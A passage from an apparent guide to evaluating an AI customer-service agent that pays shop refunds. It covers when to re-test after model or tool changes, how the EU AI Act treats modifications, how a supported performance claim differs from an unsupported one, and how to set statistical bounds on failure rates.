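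When the users or tools change, the owner may need to redo only part of the argument. If the shop starts selling to hotels, the old results still apply to households, but the owner has no evidence about hotels. If the payment service changes its error messages, the owner should repeat the tests that involve failed payments.

A new model affects almost every case, so the old failure rate no longer applies. The shop can run the old and new models on the same sandbox cases, replay recent messages, and then have staff approve refunds again for a while. The payment limits still protect the shop. If the maker replaces the model without notice, the harness should treat the new version as outside the boundary and stop paying refunds.

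Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it alters the intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. The shop could similarly list in advance the changes that don't need a new trial, such as a corrected spelling in the returns policy. Otherwise, the owner will have to decide each time, probably when a supplier is waiting and a new trial would be inconvenient.

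### Two claims about the shop's agent

An unsupported claim might read:

> Our AI agent resolves 98% of customer-service cases and is safe to use without supervision.

A supported claim, with illustrative figures, might read:

> From 1 July to 30 November, version 3.1 of the agent may pay refunds without staff approval, within the boundary dated 1 May. In 500 consecutive real cases in May, staff found that 3 decisions were wrong under the returns policy, counting mistakes that came to light in the following 30 days. For similar cases, the failure rate is probably below 1.6%, which is within the 2% limit the shop set before the trial. Permission ends if the model, harness, tools or returns policy changes, or if staff find three mistakes in a monthly random sample of 100 cases.

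| What the supported claim adds | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A version number | Another model or harness may have a different failure rate |
| A dated boundary | "Customer service" could include injuries, fraud and refunds of any size |
| Mistakes under the returns policy | A case can be "resolved" because the customer gave up |
| Consecutive real cases | The shop or vendor can't choose the easy ones |
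| A check after 30 days | Some mistakes, such as a broken promise, appear only later |
| An upper limit on the failure rate | Three mistakes in 500 could partly be luck |
| A limit set before the trial | The owner can't adjust the standard to fit the result |
| An end date and reasons to stop | Orders at Christmas will be different, and the agent may change |

The 1.6% comes from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. An agent that failed in 1.6% of cases would have less than a 5% chance of making three or fewer mistakes in 500 cases. The owner chooses the 2% limit, and might base it on how often staff make similar mistakes. Safety engineers in Britain often reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. If a simple check in the harness would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, the owner should add it even though the agent has met the limit.

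The supported claim does not show that the agent serves every group of customers equally well. If 40 of the 500 cases came from people who write limited English, and the agent got all 40 right, its failure rate for them could still be as high as about 7%. The owner could keep requiring staff approval for those customers until the shop has more cases, if the harness or the agent can reliably identify them.
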